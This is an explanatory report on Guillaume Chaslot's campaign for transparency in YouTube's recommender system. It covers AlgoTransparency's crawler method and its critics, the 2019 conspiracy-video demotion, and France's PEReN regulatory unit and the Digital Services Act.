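# Guillaume Chaslot's advocacy for algorithmic transparency in France and the European Union

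## Who is Guillaume Chaslot, and how did he measure what YouTube recommends?

Guillaume Chaslot is a French computer programmer who once worked on YouTube's recommender system, the software that chooses and orders the videos suggested to each viewer. In 2016 he began collecting those suggestions from outside the company, and in 2017 he founded AlgoTransparency, a project that publishes what YouTube, and later other platforms, recommend most. He uses the results to argue for algorithmic transparency, which means disclosing a recommender system's design (its goals and inputs) or its behaviour (what it recommends, and how often). The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest platforms to assess the risks that their recommender systems create for society.

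Chaslot earned a doctorate in artificial intelligence at Maastricht University and then worked at Microsoft and Google, according to AlgoTransparency's *Who we are*. His doctoral research was on the board game Go. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reports that he began working on recommendations in 2010. MIT Technology Review (2018) reports that he worked at YouTube in 2011 and then at its parent company, Google, until 2013, and that his tasks included display advertising. Google fired him that year, apparently over his performance, according to Katzowitz's *Did YouTube's recommended videos swing the election for Trump?*. Chaslot says he was fired for trying to give users more control over recommendations, a claim Google did not address when MIT Technology Review asked. By April 2017 he was working for Bayes Impact, a non-profit that writes open-source software, according to Responsible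 Intelligent Systems' *Youtube and alternative facts* (2017), a post on a Utrecht University research blog. Small grants and a Mozilla fellowship later supported AlgoTransparency, and he became an adviser to the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit critical of products that compete for attention.

### What a system built for watch time selects

Engineers have to give a recommender system a number to maximise. Until 2012 YouTube used views, which rewarded misleading titles. In Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, YouTube's Goodrow describes a viewer who wants to see a famous punch from a fight but keeps landing on videos of someone sitting at home talking about it. Each of those clicks counted as a success. On 15 March 2012 YouTube made watch time the deciding factor instead.

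In simplified form, such a system records what viewers watch and for how long. When someone opens a video, it uses these records to estimate how long that person would keep watching if each candidate video came next. It puts the videos with the highest estimates at the top of the "Up next" list, and autoplay starts the first one without a click. The system then records what the viewer does, which changes later estimates. Whether a video is true doesn't affect the ranking unless engineers add some measure of it.

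Chaslot thinks this kind of goal favours false and divisive videos for two reasons. First, somebody who comes to believe that everyone else is lying will spend a lot of time on YouTube, which he described to KQED as "a super-cool win" for the algorithm. Second, flat-earth and anti-vaccine communities put a lot of effort into their videos, the system promotes what holds attention, and other creators notice and make more of the same, as he argued in a talk summarised in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The Toxic Potential of YouTube's Feedback Loop* (2020). He also says that while at Google he built alternative recommendations that "zoom out" from a subject instead of narrowing in on it. By his account in TNW's *Algorithm researcher says 'lying on YouTube is still a profitable business'* (2020), they were easy to build but produced less watch time.

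The weak point in Chaslot's argument is the premise that such videos hold attention longer. A Google spokesperson said in 2019 that the company's own studies found more engagement with quality content, according to TNW's *'YouTube recommendations are toxic,' says dev who worked on the algorithm* (2019). Chaslot preferred to believe Mark Zuckerberg, who had said that borderline content on Facebook was more engaging. YouTube also says that since 2016 it has given more weight to viewers' "satisfaction", which it measures through surveys, likes and similar signals. If MIT Technology Review has his dates right, Chaslot may have left YouTube's team before the switch of March 2012, which would limit his inside knowledge, though he has said that watch time was the priority in his work there. The company still uses watch time as a measure. PPC Land quotes Alphabet's chief business officer, Philipp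 Schindler, telling investors in October 2025 that recommendations were "driving robust watch time growth". His remark shows that the company is pleased with the growth, but it doesn't prove that the system still maximises watch time.

### How AlgoTransparency counts suggestions

YouTube publishes how many times people have watched a video but not how many times it recommended the video. Chaslot gives the example of a video about the Parkland school shooting with 2.5 million views. YouTube might have recommended it 50 million times to get those views, or only 500,000 times, with most viewers finding it through other people. Algorithmic amplification, the extra reach an item gets because a recommender system promotes it, would account for most of the views in the first case and few in the second. Nobody outside the company can tell which case occurred.

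AlgoTransparency tries to recover part of the missing number with a crawler, a program that imitates a viewer:

1. The team picks starting points, at first search phrases such as a candidate's name or "is the earth flat or round".
2. The program runs each search from an account with no viewing history, opens a video and records what YouTube suggests beside it.
3. It opens a suggested video, records the new suggestions, and carries on for six steps.
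4. It repeats all this many times and counts how often each video came up.

AlgoTransparency published the code and told sceptics they could check a result by hand by searching for a candidate and then clicking the first suggestion six times in a row. A later version started from channels instead of searches. EU DisinfoLab's *The many faces fighting disinformation* puts their number at more than 800 "top information channels".

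Suppose the crawler starts from ten searches and follows one suggestion at each of six steps, which gives 60 suggestions. Video A appears six times, but only in two chains that kept returning to it. Video B appears five times, once in each of five chains. A ranks first by total count, with 10% of suggestions against about 8% for B, but B ranks first by number of starting points, with five against two. Neither figure measures how many people saw either video, because the crawler has no data on how many people type each search. A 10% share also doesn't prove that the system favours A, because a random draw would give the same share if one in ten of the videos YouTube could have suggested was a copy of A.

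The choice between the two rankings mattered in 2019, after the release of the Mueller report on Russia and Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Chaslot announced that the analysis of the report recommended from the most channels was a video by RT, the Russian state broadcaster. He told TNW that other videos about the report had more recommendations in total. RT's stood out because it was recommended from so many channels for two days while it had relatively few views.

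The results also depend on the starting searches. Chaslot chose topics on which he expected to find problematic videos, so a high share of flat-earth videos after a search about the shape of the earth applies to that search, not to YouTube as a whole. One early version of the tool included a rough control, which compared the first twenty recommended videos with the Google and YouTube search results for the same phrase to show whether the recommendations favored one view more strongly.

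### The elections of 2016 and 2017

Chaslot's first widely noticed result concerned the 2016 American election. He reported that more than 80% of recommended videos favoured Trump, whether the crawl began with a search for Trump or for Clinton. Guardian journalists later reviewed 1,000 of the top videos in his database by hand. According to Katzowitz, they set aside just over a third as neutral or irrelevant and judged 551 of the remaining 643 favourable to Trump. YouTube rejected the method and the conclusion, replying that its systems reflect what people search for, how many videos exist and what people choose to watch.

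The French study followed in April 2017, five days before the first round of the presidential election. Chaslot was one of six people who led it within the non-profit Data For Good, and MediaShift (2017) republished their account. From 27 March, their script searched for each of the 11 candidates once a day and followed YouTube's top three suggestions six times. By 10 April, after roughly 165 searches, they had listed 1,542 different videos, and they counted the candidates' surnames in the titles.

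Three candidates accounted for nearly 60% of all candidate mentions: Jean-Luc Mélenchon of the far left, Marine Le Pen of the National Front, and François Asselineau, a little-known advocate of leaving the EU. If mentions had been spread evenly among the eleven candidates, these three would have received about 27%. As expected, each of them came first when the crawl began with a search for his or her own name, but the same three also led when it began with any other candidate. Asselineau's result was the most surprising because he was polling below 1%.

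Counting surnames in titles is a crude measure, because an attack on Le Pen counts the same as a speech by her. The 60% is also a share of names in titles and doesn't account for how often YouTube suggested each video. The most serious problem is that the team did not report how many videos about each candidate existed. A candidate with little television coverage and busy supporters online could have a lot of videos on YouTube, and a neutral system would then suggest many of them. Comparing the results with polls doesn't account for this. The result is also hard to check afterwards, since on some days half of the most suggested videos for a candidate later disappeared from the site. The team itself raised the causal claim, that optimising for watch time promotes populists, only as a question.

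### What a crawler without a viewing history can show

Google also objected to AlgoTransparency's method in general. In 2019 it told TNW that the method does not reflect how recommendations work, and that it had been unable to reproduce most of the project's results. The obvious reason to doubt the method is that YouTube personalises its suggestions using a person's watch history, and Chaslot's crawler had none. AlgoTransparency admitted this on its site. In *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (2020), Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid also conceded it, but argued that people with a history of watching conspiracy videos would see more of them than a crawler does. That seems likely, but it doesn't show how many such people there are.

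Others collected recommendations from real users. Tracking Exposed, a friendly rival, gathered them from volunteers through a browser extension to avoid relying on a single point of observation. New York University ran the best-known test, which its researcher Megan Brown explained in The Markup's *Investigating YouTube's Ideological "Rabbit Hole"* (2022). In 2020 her team recruited about 530 people through Facebook advertisements and recorded what YouTube recommended to them during a set task. About 3% went down a "rabbit hole", which the team defined as recommendations that grew narrower and more extreme, past the outermost 5% on the left or right. Conservatives and liberals received slightly different material, with a lot of overlap. The average participant's recommendations also drifted slightly to the right, to about the position of *The Wall Street Journal*, regardless of the participant's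 own politics.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that YouTube was leading most of its viewers to extremes. They are weaker evidence against Chaslot's earlier measurements, because the panel was a convenience sample that leaned towards young, educated Democrats, and its members watched YouTube after the company's 2019 promise to recommend less borderline content. A crawler without a viewing history could detect the rightward drift, because the drift appeared regardless of the user's politics. Brown thought such crawlers can describe the system's default settings but not what people encounter from day to day.

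In 2024, Hosseinmardi and colleagues concluded that recommendations moderate partisan viewing more than they radicalise it, and that people's own preferences explain most of the variation. In *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) accept this finding but defend using crawlers with no viewing history to study a different question, namely what the system shows before it knows anything about the viewer. Their automated browsers ran from 17 January to 10 April 2022, during the French presidential campaign. In more than 12,000 sessions, each with a clean browser, the program picked a random video from YouTube's French national news section, watched for about five minutes, and let autoplay choose the next four. It recorded 1.31 million recommendations in total.

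Recommendations of television channels fell from about 96,000 at the first step to 74,000 at the fifth, while those of politicians and other creators native to YouTube rose from 51,000 to 65,000. Among politicians' channels, the far left, where the authors place Mélenchon, and the far right dominated from the first step. The paper's counts for the far left are hard to reconcile, since it gives 444,116 recommendations in one place and about 88,000 in another, and the larger figure exceeds its total for all YouTube-native channels. With either figure, the far left and far right still rank above the moderate left, the centre and the moderate right, which have a few hundred recommendations each.

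A separate team, with far more data, found something close to the pattern of 2017. It also ran into the same difficulty, as Figeac and colleagues say their design cannot determine whether the distribution reflects the supply of videos or distorts it. They gave a political label only to politicians' own channels, so a television report about a centrist candidate counts as television, not as centrist. Although the paper is new, its recordings of YouTube date from 2022.

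Two other works from 2026 examine how crawlers differ from real viewers. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking* (2026) describes a test of whether a logged-out browser gets recommendations free of personalization, as auditors assume. Automated browsers read 20 political or misinformation articles on other websites, then return to YouTube to see whether the homepage has changed. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) proposes replacing scripted accounts, which vary little and imitate people poorly, with AI agents that each act out a detailed persona. That should widen the range of viewers an audit can imitate, but the auditor still won't know how many real people resemble each invented persona.

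In his 2019 reply to Google, Chaslot said YouTube could supply that number from its own records. He told TNW he would love to know where his results were wrong, and that the best way to find out was for Google to share which videos YouTube recommends. The company gave no further information.

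## What does he ask platforms and regulators to do?

Chaslot made his most concrete demand in 2019, when he asked Google to publish which videos YouTube recommends. TNW's paraphrase of the request doesn't mention numbers, but his Parkland example implies them, since a list alone wouldn't show how often YouTube recommended each video. He had explained his reason in an April 2018 interview, *The importance of transparency and user control in machine learning* (Lorica, 2018). He said that Facebook users see when a friend posts something disturbing, but YouTube is like a television channel that shows something different to everybody, so some people can binge on propaganda without anyone else noticing. In March 2021 he still described his aim as giving "transparency to algorithms" in *Guillaume Chaslot* (2021), a short notice from the French search engine Qwant.

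He has been less exact about everything else.

### The goal of the system

In its undated *Our manifesto*, AlgoTransparency complains that platforms conceal the objective, design and training data of their systems. This implies that platforms should publish the objective, but AlgoTransparency doesn't specify what they should publish or in what form. Chaslot has been more explicit about what the objective should be. He told Lorica that YouTube could rank videos by likes and dislikes, or by asking viewers whether a video had helped them in their lives, and that extreme videos would then do worse. In his late 2019 talk, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, he proposed merging the system that enforces YouTube's content rules with the one that maximises engagement.

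Publishing more about a system's design could help people who want to manipulate it. *A Menu of Recommender Transparency Options* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2022) raises this worry about source code. AlgoTransparency replies that skilled manipulators with political or financial motives already exploit these systems, so secrecy mostly handicaps everyone else. That seems about half right. In the same 2019 talk, Chaslot described creators who switched off comments because the platform used them to identify suspicious videos. These creators had worked out the rule without anyone publishing it, but they also used what they knew to avoid detection. A platform can avoid much of this problem by publishing the system's goal and withholding the signals it uses to catch abuse.

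Trade secrets are a second reason for caution. Stray and colleagues accept that some disclosures could expose them, though they think platforms often resist transparency to avoid embarrassment. They also doubt that code alone would explain much, because even if a system gives a high weight to some type of video, viewers will see little of it if few people make it. Google's *À propos du système de recommandation de YouTube* (2021) contains a related argument that transparency is harder than it looks because the system has no fixed recipe and learns every day from more than 80 billion "signals". This is a fair objection to publishing a formula, but it has little force against publishing a count of what the system recommended.

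### Data for outsiders, and audits

AlgoTransparency also complains that platforms give researchers no interface for monitoring what their systems do. Chaslot told EU DisinfoLab that access to data was still a problem and that platforms should not decide what they share. He wanted to make his own data available and "enable everyone to use it as they want". European policymakers were then considering user notices, government audits and data-sharing with selected researchers. In *The Soap Box as a Black Box*, Leerssen (2020) similarly argued for adding data open to the public, because selective access reaches few people and makes them less independent.

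The most detailed list of data requests came from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, which was funding Chaslot's fellowship at the time. In autumn 2019 it asked YouTube to tell researchers how many times it had recommended each video and how many views resulted. Those figures would settle the Parkland question. Mozilla also asked for research accounts whose viewing history researchers could fill in themselves, which would address the main weakness of Chaslot's crawler. Mozilla published the list as its own, though Chaslot probably agreed with it.

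Companies often answer such requests by citing their users' privacy, and they have some reason to. Stray and colleagues note that from 2010 to 2015 Facebook let developers collect the profile data of users' friends without the friends' consent. But the number of times YouTube recommended a video doesn't include anyone's viewing history. Research that follows people over time is more sensitive. One protection is differential privacy, which adds random amounts to published totals so that nobody can work out whether a particular person is included. An error of 100 hardly matters in a total of 50 million, but it makes a total of three useless. The noise can also make earlier research hard to repeat. Platforms have refused much less sensitive requests too. According to Mozilla's *Tell YouTube, TikTok, Meta, LinkedIn and X*, all five companies declined to share the 1,000 most-viewed public posts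 in each EU country.

An algorithm audit ordered or run by a regulator would avoid some of these problems, because the auditor could inspect code and user data without making either public. Chaslot didn't ask for one in the manifesto or in his interviews with TNW, EU DisinfoLab and Lorica. He came closest when he told EU DisinfoLab that "external pressure" was needed, so his support for regulatory audits is an inference.

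### Responsibility for what a platform promotes

Some of his demands go beyond transparency. In June 2019 he told TNW that the best short-term solution was to delete YouTube's recommendations, or to limit them to channels a viewer subscribes to and videos that people have selected by hand. In the long term he wanted users to control the system. In March 2020 he told TNW that a company which promotes someone a billion times "should be responsible as a publisher". He was criticising Section 230, the 1996 American law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. He didn't say how many promotions would make a company responsible.

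Chaslot's call for disclosure hardly changed between 2018 and 2021, while his proposed remedies grew from better goals to user control and then to legal responsibility. He may not have changed his mind, since the interviewers asked him different questions.

Of Chaslot's demands, legal responsibility is the most open to the objection that it would give the state influence over speech. A company liable for what it promotes has a reason to stop promoting anything a government or a litigant might dislike. Techdirt, an American technology blog, argues that the First Amendment protects recommendations because they are opinions. That argument wouldn't settle a European case, but Leerssen describes similar fears of censorship in Europe, where policymakers were pressing platforms to rank content by public-interest standards.

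Counts of recommendations carry less of this risk because a platform can publish them without being told what to promote. They could even expose state influence. Chaslot told TNW that children on TikTok were learning not to criticise the Chinese government because critical posts "don't get traction", and published counts would let outsiders check his claim.

### Why he thinks the pressure must come from outside

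Chaslot's argument starts from the figure that recommendations drive 70% of what people watch on YouTube. AlgoTransparency applies the figure to views, while Mozilla applies it to viewing time. These measures differ because a ten-second visit and a two-hour film can each count as one view. Leerssen attributes the figure to YouTube, so outsiders have to take the company's word for it. It also describes how people reached a video without showing whether they would have watched it anyway.

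The political scientist Kevin Munger, in *Susan Wojcicki Wants You To Think That YouTube's Algorithm is All-Powerful*, thinks that theories blaming the algorithm are incomplete for a related reason. They suggest that Google could easily take away alternative media's power by accepting lower profits, which he considers wishful thinking. If he is right, better recommendations would reduce the audience for conspiracy videos by less than the 70% figure suggests, though outsiders would still need the counts to find out how much less.

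Chaslot also argues that fact-checkers can't keep up. If the algorithm decides 70% of views, he told EU DisinfoLab, "it's a losing battle". Mozilla's *Congratulations YouTube Now Show Your Work* says people upload 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or 720,000 hours a day. Fact-checkers only need to watch the false videos that reach many people. Chaslot hoped to work with them, and recommendation counts would help them choose what to check.

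He also thinks a company can't be relied on when it chooses what to publish about itself. Mozilla collected 22 of YouTube's responses to outside research and criticism up to July 2021. In August 2019, YouTube told *The New York Times* that its internal data contradicted research on radicalisation in Brazil, then declined to share the data. Mozilla was campaigning against YouTube and labelled every response an "excuse", which isn't always fair. In October 2019, YouTube pointed out a real flaw in AlgoTransparency's method, which counts a suggestion far down the list as much as the one at the top. YouTube could correct this flaw with its own records of which suggestions people click, which is also a reason to release them.

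### The test of 2019

On 25 January 2019 YouTube announced that it would start recommending less "borderline" content, which nearly breaks its rules, and less content that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were phony miracle cures, flat-earth videos and false claims about 9/11. The videos would stay on the site, and YouTube could still recommend them to a channel's subscribers. Chaslot called the decision a "historic victory" that would save thousands of people from rabbit holes, as Hale reported in *Former Algorithm Engineer Guillaume Chaslot Calls YouTube's Decision To Stop Recommending Conspiracy*.

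In December, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported that after more than 30 changes, Americans were spending 70% less time on average watching such content through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to.

Faddoul and colleagues, including Chaslot, collected their own data from October 2018 to February 2020. Every day they took the latest video from each of about 1,100 news and information channels and recorded the first 20 videos YouTube suggested after it. They kept the 1,000 most recommended videos of each day and analysed more than 8 million recommendations in total.

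To find the conspiracy videos, the researchers trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, on 542 conspiratorial videos and 568 others. It scored each video's likelihood of being conspiratorial from 0 to 1, based on its transcript, title, description, tags and comments. The comments mattered most, so creators could weaken this classifier too by switching them off. On 340 videos that the researchers labelled by hand, 78% of those it flagged were conspiratorial, and it caught 86% of the conspiratorial ones. They had spread these videos evenly across the range of scores, so neither percentage applies directly to YouTube's real mix of videos.

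They then calculated two shares. The raw share counted each recommendation of a flagged video in proportion to its likelihood of being conspiratorial, so 100 recommendations of a video with a likelihood of 0.7 counted as 70. The weighted share gave more weight to recommendations that appeared beside popular videos. Suppose two videos each have 20 suggestions. One has a million views and no conspiratorial suggestions, while the other has 10,000 views and four suggestions that are certainly conspiratorial. The raw share is 10%, but the weighted share is about 0.2%.

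The raw share peaked at almost 10% around the end of 2018 and the weighted share at 6%. From April 2019, recommendations of conspiracy videos fell steadily, and the raw share briefly reached 3% in early June. The weighted share then rose again, and by February 2020 it was only 40% below its level when YouTube made its announcement.

| | YouTube | Faddoul and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reported fall | 70% | 40%, weighted by views |
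| What they counted | Time people spent watching | Recommendations shown |
| Which videos | Borderline content and harmful misinformation, as YouTube defines them | Videos the classifier rated as probably conspiratorial |
| Which viewers | Americans, for channels they don't subscribe to | A simulated American visitor with no viewing history |
| Comparison | January 2019 with 17 September to 14 October 2019 | January 2019 with February 2020 |

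Both figures can be correct. If YouTube recommends 40% fewer of these videos and each remaining recommendation produces half as much viewing, watch time falls by 70% (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3). Faddoul and colleagues considered YouTube's figures mostly consistent with their raw share. Both comparisons start close to what they called a "conspiracy boom", so some of the decline might have happened without any change by YouTube. Outsiders can check the 40% figure more easily because the researchers published their channels, their training set and the videos they flagged. According to Mozilla, YouTube had released no data behind the 70% figure by February 2021.

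The outside count also showed changes in individual channels that a single average hides. Ten channels that had supplied more than 20% of the conspiratorial recommendations before April 2019 fell to under 0.5%. Five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, rose from under 0.5% to 25%. The researchers found few recommendations on the three subjects YouTube had named and none promoting conspiracies about the coronavirus, but YouTube kept recommending videos about QAnon and religious prophecy. They concluded that YouTube was technically able to demote conspiratorial videos and was choosing which ones to act on.

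AlgoTransparency claims some of the credit for the change. It writes in *Our impact* that "we prompted YouTube to change their algorithm", though on the same page it credits a joint effort by journalists, academics and NGOs. When YouTube announced the change in January 2019, it named no critic and described the change as a continuation of earlier work against clickbait. The timing doesn't show whether Chaslot's work prompted the change, because *The Guardian* published his findings almost a year before the announcement and BuzzFeed published its own investigation of YouTube's recommendations the day before it. Chaslot's account is also hard to reconcile with YouTube's. EU DisinfoLab's profile links the 30 changes he takes credit for to terrorist content in 2017, while YouTube dates its 30 changes from January 2019. He may well have contributed to the pressure on YouTube, but only the company's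 internal records could show how much.

### Experiments instead of counts

Even perfect counts wouldn't show how recommendations affect people. Chaslot's claim that they push viewers towards extremes is a causal one, and Stray and colleagues point out that data alone can't answer many causal questions. A company can answer them with an experiment, in which it gives a randomly chosen group of users a changed version of its recommender system and compares what they go on to watch with what users of the old version watch.

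Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2022) want regulators and the public to learn how recommender systems affect users through the methods companies already use internally. In *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*, written for the Global Partnership on AI, a forum of governments and experts, they proposed studying whether these systems change users' attitudes towards terrorist and violent extremist content. They argued that companies could run these studies without compromising users' privacy or the companies' intellectual property. Unlike Chaslot, they did not propose making platforms legally responsible for their recommendations.

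For questions about harm, Knott and colleagues' proposal is better than counting recommendations. But counts would reveal that YouTube had promoted an RT video from hundreds of channels last week, which a study of attitudes to extremism would miss. The proposal also depends on the company's cooperation, which Chaslot thinks outsiders can't rely on. Knott and colleagues spent a year looking for a company to take part in a pilot. Twitter and Microsoft eventually joined one with the American and New Zealand governments, but news of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter came just as the report on the work was going to press. Knott and colleagues suggested that an independent regulatory body could coordinate later pilots.

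AlgoTransparency calls transparency "a first step" towards accountability, accepting that counts and experiments change nothing unless somebody can act on the results. Faddoul and colleagues could measure the 2019 rebound but could only guess at its cause. Creators might have learned to evade the new rules, or YouTube might have replaced manual checks with automated ones or relaxed its criteria because engagement fell. When *The New York Times* covered the study in March 2020, YouTube responded by repeating the 70% figure.

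## What part has he had in French digital regulation?

Chaslot's best-documented work in France is the 2017 election study he carried out with a non-profit. No source found gives him a post at a French ministry or regulator, or a title, dates or tasks at PEReN (Pôle d'expertise de la régulation numérique), the state's data-science unit for platform regulation. His biography on AlgoTransparency's team page lists no French public body. PEReN's annual reports for 2021 to 2023 don't mention him either, but this proves little because the only staff member they name is the director, Nicolas Deffieux.

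The French Senate's inquiry into TikTok opened its hearings on 13 March 2023 with Marc Faddoul, Chaslot's co-author on the 2020 study of conspiracy videos (Sénat, *La tactique TikTok*, 2023). By then Faddoul was running two monitoring groups, Tracking Exposed and AI Forensics. His appearance shows that French politicians were interested in outside measurement of recommender systems, but it isn't evidence that Chaslot influenced them.

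PEReN is relevant to Chaslot's campaign because it does for the French state some of what he wanted outsiders to be able to do, even though he has no documented link to it.

### A unit that advises but cannot punish

The French government created PEReN by decree on 31 August 2020, after work on new platform rules that began in 2018. According to PEReN's *Rapport d’activité 2021*, it answers jointly to the ministers for the economy, communication and digital affairs. It had seven staff at the end of 2020 and 16 a year later, and its staffing limit rose to 25 in 2023.

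PEReN lends its data scientists to ministries and independent regulators under signed agreements that set out the work. It has no regulatory powers, so it can't fine a platform or rule that one has broken the law. Its tools search for signs of a breach, which the regulator then interprets. For Arcom, the audiovisual and digital regulator, it built a tool to check whether video-on-demand services promote French and European works as the law requires, even though each subscriber sees a different selection.

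Deffieux's case for the unit resembles Chaslot's case for outside pressure. In the 2021 report he wrote that regulators mostly read what platforms publish and send them questionnaires. He added that a company could answer wrongly by mistake or, in rare cases, hide an illegal practice if it knew someone was watching. He cited Volkswagen, which had found ingenious ways around routine checks on its cars. He wanted regulators to be able to check platforms without warning them or needing their help.

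The two men could easily have reached this view separately. PEReN developed its approach with Inria, the French national institute for computing research, and traces it to testing methods in the physical sciences. It calls the approach "black-box" analysis, in which the auditor feeds carefully chosen inputs to a system and analyses the outputs without seeing its code, model or data. AlgoTransparency's crawler also fits that description, but so do many other audits.

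### The power to collect public data

PEReN soon had trouble getting data. Some platforms refused to cooperate, and even public data was hard to collect because French law was not precise enough about automated collection. PEReN warned that these obstacles could stop a project or leave regulators with badly designed tools.

Parliament responded with Article 36 of the law of 25 October 2021, which allows a state service to collect publicly accessible platform data for experiments. A decree of 21 April 2022 named PEReN as that service. In this law an experiment means designing and testing a tool that could help regulate platforms. It works as follows:

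1. PEReN notifies the platform and puts safeguards in place for the data.
2. It collects public data, usually automatically. The platform has to cooperate and can't block it.
3. It builds and tests the tool without disrupting the service. It can't use facial recognition.
4. It destroys the data. It may give the finished tool to a ministry or regulator, but not the data it collected.

Each year PEReN also has to send an evaluation of its experiments to Parliament and to the CNIL, the French data-protection authority.

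These rules prevent PEReN from using an experiment to build a case against a platform. A regulator that wants evidence has to run the tool again under its own powers. Deffieux's point about Volkswagen also applies to the advance notice, since a platform that knows about an experiment could behave differently while it lasts. This matters little when testing whether a tool works, but it would matter a lot if somebody used the results to judge the platform.

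Parliament has since amended Article 36 through the law on securing and regulating the digital space (SREN), which took its final form on 21 May 2024. PEReN's *Rapport d'activité 2023* explains the changes. Experiments can now cover providers of AI systems as well as platforms. The amended article also states that PEReN's public research, which is legally separate from its experiments, can serve to detect and understand systemic risks as defined in the Digital Services Act (DSA). PEReN must destroy research data when the work ends, and no later than five years after collecting them. Another article allows Arcom to ask PEReN for help with algorithm audits and other technical questions, which PEReN provides independently.

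### What PEReN has tried on recommender systems

PEReN launched its first five experiments in July 2022. One concerned "filter bubbles", in which a recommender system narrows a user's suggestions to almost a single subject. PEReN's *Rapport d’activité 2022* describes a prototype that simulated users on an unnamed video-sharing social network. The tool worked out each video's subject from keywords in its description. It then checked whether a subject became more common in the recommendations after the simulated user had watched videos about it.

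Suppose five of a new user's first 100 recommendations are about dieting, and the number rises to 60 after the user watches a few dozen dieting videos. The tool should detect this rise. But if most of the 60 videos have descriptions like "wait for the end", it will miss those videos and report little change.

PEReN found that on a number of social networks a video's description helps people find it but doesn't summarise it, so descriptions alone could not reveal a filter bubble. The tool would have to analyse the images and sound as well. Chaslot's 2017 count of surnames in titles had a similar weakness. In 2023 PEReN continued the project as public research, with a version that analyses the videos themselves. The 2023 report gives no figure for how often filter bubbles occur or how narrow they get.

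A second experiment created fictitious users with different browsing histories to test how personalisation changes what a platform shows. Chaslot's crawler had no such profiles. PEReN concluded that the profiles work, but that much of the code is specific to each platform, so regulators can't share one ready-made set.

In 2021, the Ministry of Culture had already asked PEReN and Inria how an outsider could audit a system that recommends content. They examined three kinds of audit. The auditor can compare what different groups of users receive, look for categories of content that benefit more than others, or build a simplified model of the system to find out which inputs matter most. AlgoTransparency's counts are closest to the second. All three need representative data, and collecting it is the main difficulty for anyone outside the company. The study made no finding about a particular platform.

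The unit's 2023 work on diversity comes closest to Chaslot's main argument. PEReN writes that a system built to maximise viewing time can produce recommendations with little variety, which may reinforce existing biases. This is milder than his claim that watch time favours false and divisive videos, and PEReN did not test it on a platform. Instead, it looked for ways to measure variety, including how far recommendations are from what a viewer has already watched. For someone who has only ever watched football, five rugby videos and five opera videos are equally uniform as lists, but the opera videos are much further from that person's history. PEReN's measure captures this difference by using the viewer's history and a tree of subjects, in which rugby and football might share the branch "sport". PEReN then tried the measure on a dataset.

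In 2021 PEReN also examined which categories of video were available on YouTube in France, and in what quantities, for Hadopi, an anti-piracy agency that later became part of Arcom. A similar inventory of political videos would fill the main gap in Chaslot's French study, which lacked a count of the videos about each candidate.

Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan, academics who study YouTube, spoke at PEReN's research seminar on 24 May 2022 about the site's recommender system and elections. Le Merrer later co-wrote the 2026 paper on YouTube's recommendations during the spring 2022 presidential campaign.

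### Work with the European Commission

PEReN gave technical support to the French officials who negotiated the DSA. It signed a cooperation agreement with the European Commission in 2023 and renewed it in 2024. According to PEReN, the two exchange practices and expertise under the agreement to support the application of the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, a companion law on competition. In February 2024, PEReN and the Commission held a hackathon in Brussels, where participants built open-source tools for studying platforms' algorithms.

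The Commission also has its own technical unit, the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency in Seville. PEReN says the Commission chose a model similar to PEReN's when it set up the centre. PEReN presented its filter-bubble work at the centre's launch.

In 2025, a speaker at a hearing of the Assemblée nationale's inquiry into TikTok described PEReN and a network of French regulators created by the SREN law as two French initiatives to reduce gaps in information between the Commission and national regulators. PEReN's remit has also grown. It helps authorities regulate AI as well as platforms, according to an undated job notice for its head of research and ethics (*Directeur (trice) de Projets*).

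### A state unit compared with an outside monitor

PEReN's main advantage over AlgoTransparency is legal. Article 36 stops platforms from blocking experiments by PEReN, a state service, but doesn't protect private projects such as AlgoTransparency. If unclear rules on automated data collection held back a government unit, they probably discourage a small group without lawyers at least as much.

PEReN has less of an advantage over Chaslot in access to data. Its experiments use publicly accessible data, so they can't show how many times YouTube recommended a video. Regulators with investigative powers can demand more, and PEReN can assist them. In 2021 it supplied the French competition authority with code, computing time and a member of staff who served as an outside investigator. Chaslot has had no comparable access since he left Google.

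AlgoTransparency has more freedom to choose its subjects than PEReN, which draws up its yearly programme with the administrations it serves and submits it to three ministers for approval. Those ministers belong to a government with its own interest in elections, so PEReN would find it awkward to propose a study like the 2017 one, and critics could easily distrust the results. Chaslot needed nobody's approval, but he chose topics on which he expected to find problematic videos. A unit that takes requests from many administrations has less reason to do that.

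The two differ most in what they can publish. All three PEReN reports open with a note that some projects are missing or only vaguely described because they can be highly confidential. The reports often omit results even for the projects they describe. In 2023, for instance, the Ministry of Culture had PEReN study how personalisation affects the visibility and variety of French media on a video platform. That year's report omits the platform's name and the findings.

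Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a platform that knew exactly how a regulator's tool worked could adjust its behaviour to pass the test, and a company under investigation may have done nothing wrong. PEReN is also fairly open about its methods. By mid-2024 it had published 15 collections of code that anyone could use, along with plain-language studies of subjects such as age checks and online advertising.

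Outsiders can use the code to repeat a method, but they would have to collect new data, and by then the platform may have changed. Chaslot kept his database of recommended videos, so *Guardian* journalists could check his 2016 result by hand. PEReN has to destroy the data from its experiments, so journalists would find it harder to check even a finding it was free to publish.

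## What part did he have in the Digital Services Act, and does it deliver what he asked for?

The only evidence found for Chaslot's part in the Digital Services Act (DSA) is one sentence on the website of his own project, AlgoTransparency, which says the European Commission "consulted us while drafting" the DSA and the Digital Markets Act. The site gives no date, meeting, document or official's name. It is more precise about the project's influence in the United States, giving the title of a congressional testimony that used its YouTube research and dating a letter from Congress to January 2021.

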